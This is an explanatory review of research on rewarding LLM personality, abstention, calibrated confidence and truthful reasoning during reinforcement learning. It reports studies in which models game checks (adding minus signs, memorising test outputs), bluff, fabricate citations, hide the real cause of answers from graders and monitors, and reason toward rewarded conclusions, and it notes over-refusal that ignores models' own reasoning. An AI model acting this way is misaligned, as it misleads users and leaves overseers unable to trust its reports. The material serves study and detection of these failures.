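Developers sometimes train a whole personality instead of one quality such as warmth. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) gave three small open models 11 personalities, including sarcastic, poetic and loving. For each personality, they wrote roughly ten first-person statements, such as one about using gentle teasing to keep a conversation friendly. A larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, answered prompts in character, and the researchers trained each small model to favor those answers over its own. Each small model then generated descriptions of itself and conversations with itself, and was trained on them.

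To measure the result, the researchers told each model to choose one of two traits to adopt, and a judge guessed the choice from the reply. Across about 150 traits, the desired ones became more common and opposing ones less common. Different models given the same personality also became more alike, with the average correlation between their trait rankings rising from 0.44 to 0.87. General abilities changed little. However, the judge, GLM 4.5 Air, had also written the example answers, so this measure is not independent. Training also used no graded reward, so its success is little evidence of whether such a reward would be safe.

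In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) wrote constitutions, documents that set out how a model should behave, with rules on honesty, avoiding harm and not gaming tests. Two arbitrary preferences, for certain cheeses and for America, made it easy to see what the model had learned. They trained gpt-oss-20b on documents about the constitution and on example answers, then ran 60 steps of GRPO, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 judging whether each answer followed the rules.

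Afterwards, the models almost always chose a listed cheese over a disliked one and an American company over a foreign one, which the original model rarely did. This is firmer evidence than a rating of warmth would be, because a forced choice between two named options can be scored without judging style. But most of what people mean by tone has no such checkable answer, and the documents and examples had already taught the constitution before the graded reward was added. Science knowledge and instruction following ended close to their original levels, but two of the three models took harmful actions somewhat more often in a simulated workplace test. Lying on an honesty benchmark fell during the earlier stages, then returned close to its original rate after the reinforcement learning.

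## Honesty: paying for "I don't know" and for stated confidence

A reward that gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else trains a model to guess. If the model has a chance p of being right, guessing scores p on average and "I don't know" scores 0. Guessing therefore scores higher even on a stranger's birthday, where p is about 1 in 365. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of one of the paper's authors and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

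Some of these errors begin before reinforcement learning. Kalai and colleagues show that a model trained only to predict text will make mistakes about facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If a fifth of the birthdays in its training text appear only once, they expect it to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach the model to admit what it doesn't know, but most benchmarks score "I don't know" as a failure, and developers train models to do well on them. Kalai and colleagues want to change how the main benchmarks score answers, because a few extra tests for made-up facts would not outweigh those benchmarks.

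### The price of an error

The usual remedy is a three-way reward of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −L for an error. Answering then earns p − L(1 − p) on average, which is above zero when

p > L/(1 + L).

With a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, the model should answer when it is more than 50% sure. A penalty of 3 raises the threshold to 75%, and a penalty of 9 raises it to 90%. This is Chow's rule, from a 1970 paper on recognition systems that can reject an input.

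The rule describes an ideal decision-maker who already knows p, but GRPO uses only the scores of a few sampled responses. Suppose the policy abstains once and answers wrongly three times on the same question, with L = 1. The average score is −0.75, so the abstention gets an advantage of +0.75 and each error gets −0.25. A different penalty would change the size of these advantages but not their signs, so any group made up only of errors and abstentions reinforces abstention.

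That is the right lesson if the model has no hope of answering. But a model that gets a question right 20% of the time will still give three wrong answers in a row about half the time, and further training might have raised that 20%. Nor does a correct answer in the group always reverse the push. With one correct answer, one abstention and two errors, the average is −0.25 and the abstention still gains. In general, before any division by the spread of scores, its advantage is

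(L × errors − correct answers) / group size.

Until correct answers outnumber errors by a factor of L, training makes the model answer less often, which leaves fewer correct answers to reinforce.

### Gains from a three-way reward

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trained two models with L = 1 and compared the results with those from a right-or-wrong reward. It used four sets of factual questions, with and without retrieved documents. These are the average percentages of correct and wrong answers, and the rest are abstentions.

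| Model and setting | Before training (correct / wrong) | Right-or-wrong reward | Three-way reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, no documents | 32.1 / 53.1 | 36.7 / 63.3 | 31.0 / 20.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, documents | 37.7 / 54.1 | 52.2 / 47.7 | 44.4 / 18.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, no documents | 22.7 / 61.4 | 28.6 / 70.6 | 18.6 / 12.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, documents | 38.6 / 46.5 | 47.9 / 50.1 | 37.6 / 14.6 |

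The right-or-wrong reward nearly eliminated abstention, as expected from Kalai and colleagues' argument, and made wrong answers more common in three of the four rows. The three-way reward cut errors by more than half in all four rows, but its share of correct answers was 6 to 10 percentage points lower than with the right-or-wrong reward.

In Wei and colleagues' headline result, for Llama with documents on one benchmark, errors fell from 43.5% to 19.4% and a truthfulness score rose from 5.3 to 37.2. That score is the share of correct answers minus the share of errors. The reward uses the same formula, so the separate rates are more informative. These rates also show that the models did not exactly learn Chow's rule, which is to answer only when the chance of being right is above 50%. On the hardest questions without documents, Qwen answered only about 9% of the time, but most of those answers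 were wrong.

Telling a model about the penalty does not replace training. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) gave 11 leading models of the time, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, questions in mathematics, medicine and science. The prompt allowed them to abstain and stated a penalty of up to 100 points per error. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time and got over 10% of answers wrong.

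Their training method, Reinforced Hesitation, uses the three-way reward with different penalties. They first trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on logic puzzles about people who either always lie or always tell the truth. With no penalty, about 15% of its answers were wrong. With penalties of 1, 2 or 5, errors fell below 2%, and the model abstained on 60–95% of the hard puzzles but only 5–10% of the easy ones.

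On difficult competition mathematics, a 4-billion-parameter model made errors on 11.4% of problems with no penalty, 6.25% with a penalty of 1 and 2.75% with a penalty of 10. The penalty of 1 lowered the share of correct answers by only about one point. With the penalty of 10, the model abstained on 34% of problems. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) similarly reports that moderate rewards for abstaining reduce errors without a severe loss of accuracy, particularly in larger models.

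Each penalty required its own model. When Mohamadi and colleagues trained one model on varying penalties stated in the prompt, its abstention rate changed by only 8 percentage points across the range, compared with 34 for the separately trained models. The separate models can also be queried in sequence, starting with the most cautious and moving to a less cautious one after each abstention. This solved 90.0% of the mathematics problems with an average of 1.6 queries, compared with 91.1% for a majority vote over 16 answers from the unpenalized model.

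### When the model stops answering

Mohamadi and colleagues also saw the three-way reward fail. A penalty of 20 led the model to abstain on every puzzle. With a penalty of 10, abstention on easy puzzles rose to 97% around step 80 and then fell back to 10% by step 300.

A penalty of 1 can be enough to cause this. In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B on factual questions that it initially answered correctly 39% of the time and wrongly 55% of the time. With the smallest of three batch sizes, the model soon abstained on every question, and it stopped learning because all its scores were equal. Gao and colleagues attribute the abstention to groups containing only errors and abstentions, which were the most common kind of group affecting abstention early in training.

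Their remedy gives abstaining a full point if no response in the group is correct, and otherwise scores it the same as an error. Training begins with a stage in which half of the questions use an ordinary right-or-wrong reward, so that the model first learns to answer more questions. Using that reward for all questions in the first stage failed because the model stopped abstaining, which left the second stage no abstentions to reinforce.

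| Reward | Llama-3.1-8B (correct / abstained / wrong) | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.7 / 6.0 / 55.3 | 23.0 / 32.5 / 44.5 |
| Three-way reward | 34.9 / 53.6 / 11.5 | 11.9 / 83.0 / 5.1 |
| KARL | 42.7 / 40.6 / 16.7 | 26.3 / 49.5 / 24.2 |

KARL produces more correct answers than the plain three-way reward, but also more errors. When errors are subtracted from correct answers, KARL scores higher for Llama, 26.0 to 23.4, but lower for Qwen, 2.1 to 6.8. KARL also discourages abstention on some questions that the model mostly gets wrong. For example, if the model answers a question correctly 10% of the time, 57% of groups of eight answers will contain at least one correct answer, which is enough for KARL to discourage abstention.

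*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) shows that the damage can reach questions the model knows well. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on a mix of easy and hard trivia, chosen so that answering everything would lose points on average, and tracked 500 easy questions that were not in the training data. The median probability of answering these fell from 1.000 to below 0.008 within ten steps. When forced to answer, the model was still right at least 94% of the time.

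The hard questions caused this. When Che and colleagues removed the reward signal from those questions and changed nothing else, the median stayed at 1.000 in all three runs. The reward signal on the hard questions had taught the model a general tendency to abstain, because the model uses the same parameters for every question.

A penalty for drifting from the base model does not prevent this collapse. If the policy answers with probability s, the reward and penalty gradients on that decision are both multiplied by s(1 − s), so both vanish as s approaches zero. The penalty is also small. For a base model that answers 88% of questions, abstaining on all of them has a KL divergence of 2.1, which subtracts about 0.02 points per question at β = 0.01. The average reward rises from a negative number toward zero during the collapse, so the training curve looks like steady improvement.

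Dividing by the group's standard deviation, as the original GRPO does, also means that once abstention is common, the developer's chosen penalty no longer controls how sure the model has to be to answer. When only one response in a group of G is an answer and the rest are abstentions, that answer's advantage is +√(G − 1) if it is right and −√(G − 1) if it is wrong, whatever the penalty. A penalty of 9 then has the same effect as a penalty of 1, and the confidence threshold for answering drops from 90% to 50%.

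This effect makes no difference in TruthRL, where the penalty was already 1. Che and colleagues suggest that TruthRL's training data may also have been easy enough that answering earned more reward than refusing on average. They designed their own experiment to trigger the collapse, and it forced the model to choose between answering and refusing with its first token. They did not test free-form refusals. In a single run, a 7-billion-parameter model also collapsed within ten steps, but it began answering again after more than 6,000.

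### When an unverifiable claim pays better

"I don't know" is one response that earns a guaranteed reward without proof. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) studies the general case. In its main example, a model reads a short program and decides whether it has a bug. If the model reports a bug, it must give an input on which the program fails, which a checker can confirm. If it says the program is correct, no test can prove it right. Any claim that a program is correct earns b, and a bug report that the checker accepts earns r.

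On a program with a bug, claiming that it is correct is a bluff that always earns b. If the model finds a valid failing input with probability p, an honest attempt earns pr on average. Their basic prediction is that honesty survives when

pr/b > 1.

One of their coding models started with p = 0.735, so if a bluff earns 0.3 points, a confirmed bug has to earn more than 0.41 points.

They tested this on two coding models, on a logic task and on abstention in arithmetic, for seven conditions in all. The logic task asks whether a conclusion follows from given facts and rules. The model can bluff by claiming that it follows, or it can say that it doesn't and list everything that does, which a program can check. They define collapse as giving the honest verdict at most 20% of the time, and no run with a ratio above 1 collapsed. In six conditions, they found both a ratio that collapsed and one that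 survived. The two lay on either side of 1 in four of those conditions, and in the other two, some runs survived slightly below 1.

Those survivors had won what Bottman and Oblomkov call a race between two effects of training. Below the threshold, training favors bluffs, so honest attempts become rarer. But the checker rewards only valid attempts, so the remaining honest attempts get better and the success rate p rises. At a ratio of 0.95 on the easier logic task, honesty fell to between 6% and 48% in four runs, then recovered to between 68% and 85%. By then p had risen from 0.77 to about 0.87, which brought the ratio to about 1.06. At a ratio of 0.80, honest attempts disappeared too soon and every run collapsed.

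To confirm that the checking mattered, Bottman and Oblomkov replaced the checker with random rewards for honest verdicts. The average reward matched what the checker gave at the start, but better attempts received nothing extra. In nine matched pairs of runs below the threshold, every run with random rewards collapsed, while five of the checked runs survived and two ended undecided. They also predicted, before the results were known, that each of three runs on a harder logic task had a 4–13% chance of recovering fully, and none did.

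### The dip, the ceiling and a schedule

Programs without bugs complicate the threshold. On these, "correct" is the right verdict, and learning to say so also makes the model say it about programs with bugs. To a first approximation, a training step increases honesty when

p̃r/b > 1 + κ.

Here p̃ is the success rate on programs where the model's verdict still varies, and κ is the influence of the bug-free programs. κ equals s · (W_o c)/(W_t b), where W_o and W_t measure how much the model's verdicts still vary on bug-free and buggy programs, respectively, c is the penalty for a wrong verdict on a bug-free program, and s is how strongly an update on one kind of program affects the other.

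This pull is strong at first and fades as the model's verdicts on the bug-free programs stabilize. Runs just above the basic threshold therefore get worse before they recover. At a ratio of 1.25, the first coding model identified 66% of the buggy programs at the start and 0% by step 30. A developer watching these early steps would probably have stopped the run, but the rate had climbed back to 39% when training ended at step 100.

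Removing the bug-free programs from training eliminated the dip, but it caused the opposite error. After 30 steps, the model reported a bug in every program.

Too large a reward for finding bugs has a similar effect. Bottman and Oblomkov predicted that both coding models would begin reporting bugs that aren't there above a ratio of about 2.2. At a ratio of 2, the models recognized 79% and 78% of bug-free programs as correct, about as many as before training. At 3, they recognized only 45% and 52%. The dip disappears at a ratio of about 2.1 for these models, so only a narrow range, from about 2.1 to 2.2, avoids both the dip and the false bug reports.

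They suggest starting with a generous reward for honest attempts and lowering it once the model succeeds often enough to make the lower reward safe. On the harder logic task, they first rewarded only valid proofs and lists, which raised p from 0.66 to 0.77. They then cut the reward to a level at which the original model's ratio would have been 0.92. The improved model stayed at least 67% honest in three runs. Models trained at that level from the start fell to between 4% and 15% honest and ended at 47% or lower.

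The abstention test fits the same formula. Adding L to every score in the three-way reward leaves GRPO's advantages unchanged, and abstaining then earns b = L while a correct answer earns r = 1 + L. The threshold pr/b = 1 becomes

L = p/(1 − p).

Bottman and Oblomkov used Qwen2.5-1.5B, which was right 70.1% of the time on grade-school arithmetic problems, so the threshold penalty was 2.34. At a quarter of the threshold, the model abstained on at most 3% of problems. At four times the threshold, it abstained on 99% or more, including every problem it had solved in all eight attempts before training. At 1.25 times the threshold, it still answered 94% of problems, because its accuracy soon rose past the 75% that this penalty requires.

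The formula also roughly fits Mohamadi and colleagues' puzzles. Their model reached 84% accuracy with no penalty, so the formula puts the highest safe penalty at about 5. Penalties up to 5 worked, 10 caused the temporary crisis, and 20 caused permanent collapse. A developer can therefore estimate a safe penalty by measuring the model's accuracy before training, as long as the questions are representative.

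But this threshold depends on average accuracy, whereas Chow's rule applies to each question separately. In the arithmetic test, models trained below the threshold penalty still answered most of the problems they usually got wrong. The puzzle model learned to be more selective, perhaps because its easy and hard puzzles were clearly different. Bottman and Oblomkov used models of at most 3.8 billion parameters, trained them for no more than 200 steps, and ran many settings only once. They also did not divide advantages by the standard deviation. They calculate that doing so would lower the threshold for one model to about 0.77, but have not tested this.

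### Rewarding accurate confidence

Abstention reduces a model's uncertainty to a yes-or-no decision. The alternative is for the model to answer every question and state how sure it is. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to give an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1, with the reward

R = a − (q − a)²,

where a is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The squared term is the Brier score, long used to evaluate weather and other forecasts.

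Honest reporting maximizes this reward. If the answer has a true probability p of being right, the average Brier penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

Only the first term on the right depends on the report, and it is zero when q = p. If the model has a 60% chance of being right, the average penalty is 0.24 for reporting 0.6 and 0.33 for reporting 0.9. With an honest report, the whole reward averages p − p(1 − p) = p², so the model also gets the highest average reward by giving the answer most likely to be right.

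The correctness term is essential because, under the Brier score alone, a model could give a knowingly wrong answer, report zero confidence and get a perfect score. Adding the term does not fix every scoring rule. With a logarithmic penalty, an honest answer with a 50% chance of being right scores 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberate error with zero confidence scores higher, at 0.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions that require combining several passages, some of which they had removed. Accuracy was 62.1%, compared with 63.0% for a right-or-wrong reward. Calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, was 0.03 instead of 0.37. On six other sets of questions, calibration error was 0.21 instead of 0.46, and accuracy was slightly higher.

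A model can have a low calibration error even if its confidence doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones. For example, a model that is right 62% of the time would get a perfect calibration score by reporting 62% confidence in every answer. Another measure is the chance that a random correct answer gets a higher confidence than a random wrong one, which would be 50% if confidence were unrelated to correctness. It was 69% after this training and 50% with the right-or-wrong reward. Despite this improvement, a user relying on the stated confidence would still often trust the wrong answer.

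Later tests have given conflicting results on whether training stated confidence works better than rewarding abstention. Che and colleagues recommend training confidence and letting the developer choose a cutoff afterward, because a model that always has to answer can't learn to abstain on every question. They also show that the correctness term should count for more than the Brier term. With equal weights, the average reward is p², where p is the model's chance of answering correctly. This curve is almost flat near zero, so the model gains little reward from improving on questions it almost always gets wrong.

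With double weight on correctness, their 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 43% to 69%, and its confidence passed the cutoff on about 80% of questions, up from 47%. However, they used a small trained classifier to read its confidence from its internal state, so the result provides little evidence about confidence expressed in words.

Mohamadi and colleagues compared the two approaches on competition mathematics, where their model had stated its confidence in words. Rewarding abstention worked as well as rewarding stated confidence when errors carried no penalty, and better when they did. Their model was right on nearly 90% of problems, so moderate penalties posed little risk of collapse. For Che and colleagues' trivia model, however, answering every question in the mixture lost points. Confidence training therefore looks safer when a model is often wrong, though abstention training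 can do better when the model is usually right.

### True claims that don't answer the question

A long answer can contain dozens of claims, some true and some false. The simplest factuality reward is precision, the share of claims that a checker can support. This reward encourages shorter answers, because an answer with 20 claims, two of them false, scores 90%, while an answer with one safe claim scores 100%.

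*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) reports that training on precision alone raised precision by 24.7 percentage points across six benchmarks, and the answers also contained more supported claims. But the model was exploiting the reward, because more accurate answers were not necessarily better responses to the question. Adding a relevance reward, which compares the answer's quality with the base model's, largely fixed this. Precision still rose by 23.1 points and the amount of detail by 23%, and a judge preferred the new answers 54.4% of the time.

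The problem returned when the researchers gave a large weight to a bonus for detail. The model made 88% more factual claims than the base model, and its precision was still 22 points higher, but its win rate fell to 45.7%. Its answers were slightly worse overall even though every measure of factuality had improved. Mahmoud and colleagues found similar padding with medical rubrics, but here most of the added claims were true.

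*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) guards against both extremes by adding a score from a model of human preferences and a penalty for excessive length. These additions bring back the weaknesses of learned rewards, so factuality training for long answers depends partly on a quality judgment that fact-checking can't provide.

### Honesty about the model's own conduct

In all of these experiments, someone could check the model's claims against the world or an answer key. But a model also makes claims about itself, such as that it ran the tests, read the whole document or refused for a particular reason. A grader can use a log to check whether the model ran the tests, but not whether its stated reason for refusing was the real one. Without a reference answer, the grader may reward an invented reason that sounds plausible.

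OpenAI's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (Joglekar, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt to reward this kind of honesty separately. After GPT-5 Thinking answered, it was asked to write a confession, a report on how well the answer had followed the letter and spirit of its instructions. A grader scored the confession only for honesty, and the score did not affect the reward for the original answer, so the model lost no reward by admitting a shortcut. In tests for made-up facts, ignored instructions, scheming and reward hacking, the model often admitted faults that its answer had concealed. Training made its confessions only modestly more honest.

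Keeping the two rewards separate removes the most obvious incentive to lie, but the grader still has to recognize an honest confession. If the model doesn't detect its own mistake, it can't admit it, and a grader that misses the same mistake will reward the model for reporting none.

Bottman and Oblomkov's analysis suggests where this could go wrong. A specific admission is like a bug report, because a grader can look for the fault in the transcript, whereas "I followed all the instructions" is like a claim that a program is correct, which the grader can only fail to disprove. Suppose a clean report gets a reward of b when the grader finds no fault, and a confirmed admission gets r. The policy may learn to deny faults that the grader tends to miss. If r is much larger than b, it may learn to confess to things it didn't do. Nobody has yet measured the thresholds at which these problems appear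 for confessions.

Another possible check is to examine the model's internal activations. Before training the model on the easier logic task, Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a simple classifier to these activations to predict whether a conclusion followed. In ten models that later collapsed into bluffing, the classifier still ranked a random true case above a random false one at least 92% of the time, so the models still distinguished the two internally even though their answers no longer did. But the classifier's scores had shifted. With its original cutoff, it wrongly accepted between 55% and 98% of the false cases, so a monitor built before training would have missed most of the bluffs.

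## Whether models invent reasons and evidence to satisfy a check

A rubric can award points for a citation, an explanation or a reason for refusing. A grader can usually tell whether the reply contains one, although Mahmoud and colleagues' graders sometimes credited explanations that weren't there. Checking whether the reason is true or led to the decision is harder. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* points out that a reward model receives only the text, not the computation that produced it.

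Suppose a model recommends a drug and cites a clinical trial. The trial may not exist. Or the trial may be real, but the model recommended the drug because the user asked for it by name. Or the model may have reviewed the evidence and dismissed every study against the drug because its training rewarded recommending it.

A database search can expose an invented trial. Someone has to remove the user's request and see whether the model's recommendation changes to expose the request's hidden influence. A slanted review is harder to detect because the written reasoning may accurately record how the model reached its answer.

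### Fabricated citations

*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) tested 12 open models on 900 questions about US court cases, scientific papers and medical studies. The models came from three families, each with one model trained only to predict text and three versions from later stages of training.

When given only the question, the later versions fabricated at least one citation in an estimated 34% of answers. Asking for at least two citations raised this to 74%. Asking for a long answer without mentioning sources raised it to 45%, so length explains only part of the increase. Among the first three text-prediction models, asking for citations lowered the rate from 9% to under 1%, mostly because they stopped citing anything. A fourth text-prediction model, added later, fabricated more when asked for citations, as the trained models did.

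This pattern doesn't show that a reward for citations caused the fabrication, although such a reward would probably produce the same pattern. A model that has learned to follow instructions will try to supply sources when asked, even if it has none. Most of the increase in fabrication had appeared by the end of the first stage of further training, in which the model imitates example answers. The final stage, which used RLVR in the Tulu 3 models, caused no measurable further increase.

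Naboulsi also trained a simple scorer to tell the later models' answers from those of text-prediction models. It used only surface features, such as the number of citations and whether the author names looked plausible. On a new model family, it scored the later model's answer higher 86% of the time, but this tendency almost disappeared when both answers had the same number of citations. A reward that counts citations without checking them would therefore favor the models that fabricate more.

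Looking up citations can misjudge whether they are real. On a sample of 50 citations, searches of five databases matched Naboulsi's own labels only 46% of the time. Adding a language model with web access raised agreement to 96%, but on a second sample with more fabrications, the combined system was right about 72% of the time. It typically erred by classifying real citations as fake.

A developer could check only some of the citations and penalize the fakes. If an accepted citation earns one point and the check catches a fake with probability q and deducts L points, a fake earns

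(1 − q) − qL

on average. Fabrication stops paying when L is greater than (1 − q)/q, which is 9 points if the check catches one fake in ten. But the same penalty falls on real citations that the check fails to find, so the model might learn to stop citing. Large penalties for wrong answers had a similar effect on Mohamadi and colleagues' puzzle model, which stopped answering.

Checking is easier for research agents, which search the web before they write, because a grader can compare each claim with the page the agent retrieved. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) uses the reward

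R = 0.6 · F₁ + 0.4 · R_fmt,

where F₁ measures how well the cited passages support the claims and R_fmt scores the format. If both run from 0 to 1, perfectly formatted citations that support nothing still earn 0.4. *Chaining the Evidence* (2026) is stricter. Its reward credits a fact only if the cited web page supports it, and also checks that the supported facts connect to the final answer.

In *DR Tulu* (2025), turning off the citation reward for the second half of training left the average benchmark score about the same, at 61.2 compared with 60.6. That average doesn't show whether invented sources became more common. No published experiment appears to vary a rubric reward and count the fabricated citations that result.

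### Rewarding critiques that match a person's

In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a reward for giving good reasons. They trained models to compare two responses, write a critique and choose the better one. The usual reward for this task depends only on the choice, which a model can get right half the time by guessing.

Models often made the correct choice but gave a flawed critique. In one example, a model correctly preferred the first of two answers about the French Revolution but said both were factually accurate, although a human reviewer had found errors in the second. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave flawed critiques for 26% of its correct choices, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet for 34%. In mathematics, correct answers rarely came with invalid reasoning, because a long calculation is hard to get right by luck.

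The researchers therefore added a reward for making the same points as a human reviewer. They tested possible graders on 49 critiques they had labeled by hand. GPT-5 mini was right 49% of the time when it judged directly whether a critique was correct, and 86% of the time when it compared the critique's main points with a human's. The sample is small, but the difference suggests that graders need a trusted reference to recognize a false reason.

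Their first version rewarded recall, the share of the human's points that the model also made. The model learned to write far too many critiques, since each extra one was another chance to match one of the human's points. Its reward rose while its benchmark results got worse.

They then switched to the F1 score, which also counts precision, the share of the model's points that match:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

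Suppose the human made two points and the model makes ten, including both of the human's. Recall is 100%, but precision is 20% and F1 is 0.33. A critique earned the extra reward only if F1 was above 0.5, so this one would not earn it.

With longer training, the model also learned to raise its score by repeating the same critique. This could work if the grader counted every copy as a match. A critique with one matching point and three others has a precision of 25%, but writing the matching point four times would raise it to 57%. Responses became extremely long, and the reward for correct choices fell. The researchers then told the grader to check for repetition first. They give no figures for either failure, so it isn't clear how quickly each developed.

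The final method still improved the model, whose scores on seven benchmarks average 63.4%, compared with 61.6% without the critique reward. (The paper reports the first average as 64.8%, which doesn't match its individual scores.) The critiques also became more varied, using 4,436 different verbs and adjectives rather than 1,633. The model rewarded only for its choices relied more on general praise such as "clear" and "comprehensive".

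Part of this success depends on a rule that gave a wrong choice no reward, however good the critique looked. Removing this rule lowered accuracy. A developer could similarly withhold points for a refusal's explanation when the model should have answered the request. But matching a human's critique shows only that the stated reason is a good one, and the model may have made its choice for another reason.

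### Reasons that leave out the real cause

In *Truthful or Fabricated?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025) showed how a reward can favor hiding the real reason for an answer. They gave Llama-3.1-8B a mathematics problem and its solution, and told it not to use the solution. Before any further training, having the solution raised accuracy by 18 percentage points but changed the share of replies that mentioned using it by less than two points.

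Reward models gave high scores to correct answers that didn't mention the solution and lower scores to those that admitted using it. When Ferreira and colleagues sampled 16 replies and kept the one with the highest reward, accuracy rose from 75.2% to 93.6% and admissions fell from 2.7% to 1.7%. The benefit of having the solution also fell, from 18.8 to 15.0 points, so much of the extra accuracy came from choosing better answers in general, not from more hidden copying.

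Their other test gives clearer evidence. The model had to choose a male or female pronoun for a person with a stated occupation, without relying on stereotypes. Choosing responses by reward raised the share of stereotypical answers from 56.7% to 72.4%. Replacing the occupation with a neutral word showed that the occupation's influence had grown from 7.6 to 20.9 points, while admissions of that influence rose by only 7 points. When the researchers trained models on the reward models' preferences, reliance on the forbidden information grew in seven of eight comparisons, and admissions grew more slowly or fell.

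The hidden cause can also be a flaw in the task. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes a code-repair task in which the model can see the tests. The model can pass them with a table of memorized outputs while its reasoning describes finding and fixing a bug.

Researchers use a similar method to study reasoning models. They add a hint to a multiple-choice question, select the cases where the hint changed the answer, and check whether the written reasoning mentions it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) recounts the results of Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Models that learned to exploit hints through reinforcement learning mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

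Young tested 12 open models, including DeepSeek-R1, on 498 questions with six kinds of hint. The models mentioned the hints at rates from 39.7% to 89.9%, so concealment is common but varies widely. A model's family and training method predicted its rate better than its size did. Models were least likely to mention hints that appealed to consistency (35.5%) or to a user's opinion (53.9%). These figures depend on the classifier, since three ways of labeling the same cases gave results up to 12.9 points apart.

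A keyword count found acknowledgments of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' private reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers. Young concludes that the models recognize the hint's influence and suppress any mention of it. Some of these omissions may be ordinary summarizing, since a short answer leaves out most of the reasoning behind it. Either way, a grader that reads only the final answer will usually miss the real reason.

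### Measuring how much of the reasoning was needed

The hint experiments depend on researchers knowing what to remove from the prompt. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) developed a test for cases where the shortcut is unknown. It is based on the idea that a model using a shortcut needs less of its reasoning to reach the rewarded answer.

1. Cut the written reasoning off at several points, from near the beginning to the end.
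2. Make the model answer immediately at each point, and record the average reward.
3. Plot the reward against the share of the reasoning used, and measure the area under the curve.
4. Flag the response if this area is larger than the model's average before reinforcement learning.

The area is about 0.9 if the model can earn 0.9 of the reward at every cutoff, and close to zero if it needs nearly all of its reasoning to find the answer.

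Researchers trained Qwen2.5 models on mathematics problems in which the correct answer was disguised as a problem number. In one response, the model reached a wrong result, appeared to correct itself, and gave the disguised answer. Cutting the reasoning short showed that the model could have given that answer much earlier. In another experiment, the checker accepted any negative number, and models learned to solve the problem normally and then add a minus sign.

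They compared the cutoff test with large language models that read the reasoning and looked for cheating. They again used the F1 score, which here combines the share of flagged responses that were really shortcuts with the share of shortcuts found. In one mathematics experiment, the cutoff test scored close to 1.0 and the language model about 0.7. In programming, the cutoff test scored 0.6 and the language model less than 0.1.

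The method suits long calculations better than refusals. If a model can answer a question with little reasoning, its written reasoning will look unnecessary whether or not it took a shortcut. Deciding whether to refuse may often take very little reasoning, so an early decision is weak evidence that the stated reason was false. The method also assumes that the model wasn't using the shortcut before training, which is doubtful for habits as common as apologizing.

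### Reasons given for refusing

When a model refuses a request, it can both give false evidence and hide its actual reason. It might cite a company rule that doesn't exist, or a real rule that had no effect on its decision. Research so far has mostly examined which reasons models give, without testing whether those reasons are true.

In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 200 harmful prompts to each of 16 models and classified the reasons the models gave for refusing. Most models mainly gave ethical reasons, such as harm or illegality, rather than citing their own rules or a lack of ability. Someone looking for invented reasons should therefore also check claims about what is dangerous or illegal, which an expert can often verify.

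Models' descriptions of their own rules are unreliable. *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (2026) compared the safety policies that four models stated with how they behaved, and the two often didn't match. The reasoning model o4-mini was the most consistent, but it couldn't state a clear policy for 29% of the 45 categories. All four models described the same type of rule in only 5 categories, though that could reflect real differences in training.

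Stated reasons may also have little effect on the decision. In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) asked models to help people get around rules that were unjust, absurd or imposed by an illegitimate authority. The models discussed the case against the rule 57.5% of the time but still declined to help. Pattison and colleagues conclude that the models' refusals are disconnected from their ability to reason about whether a rule is legitimate. Alternatively, the models may also have been weighing risks they didn't mention.

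No published experiment seems to have tested whether rewarding explanations makes models invent policies when they refuse. A developer could test this by putting a complete written policy in the prompt and training two copies of a model, only one of which is rewarded for explaining refusals. Any rule cited in a refusal but missing from the policy would be an invention. Removing a real rule from the prompt would show whether it had affected the decision.

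### Reasoning toward the rewarded answer

A model's reasoning can accurately record how it reached its answer and still be biased toward a conclusion that training rewarded. Howe and Carroll (2025) call this motivated reasoning in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*. It differs from hiding the real cause of an answer, because the model may use the distorted argument to reach that answer.

The researchers trained Llama 3 8B to write its reasoning before answering, in five separate experiments. One rewarded complying with harmful requests. The other four each rewarded one type of choice: safe options, risky options, immediate payoffs or delayed payoffs. Apart from a small penalty for bad formatting, the reward depended only on the answer. In each of ten rounds, the model wrote 16 responses to every prompt, and they trained it to favor the highest-scoring response over the lowest.

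They then gave each model written principles that called for the opposite behavior. As training continued, the models followed these principles less and increasingly reinterpreted them to justify what they had learned to do. One model wrote that a racist essay would benefit society because the resulting anger would raise awareness of racism. Another was told to choose the greatest long-term benefit. It took the immediate payoff and wrote that it might not need the money in a year.

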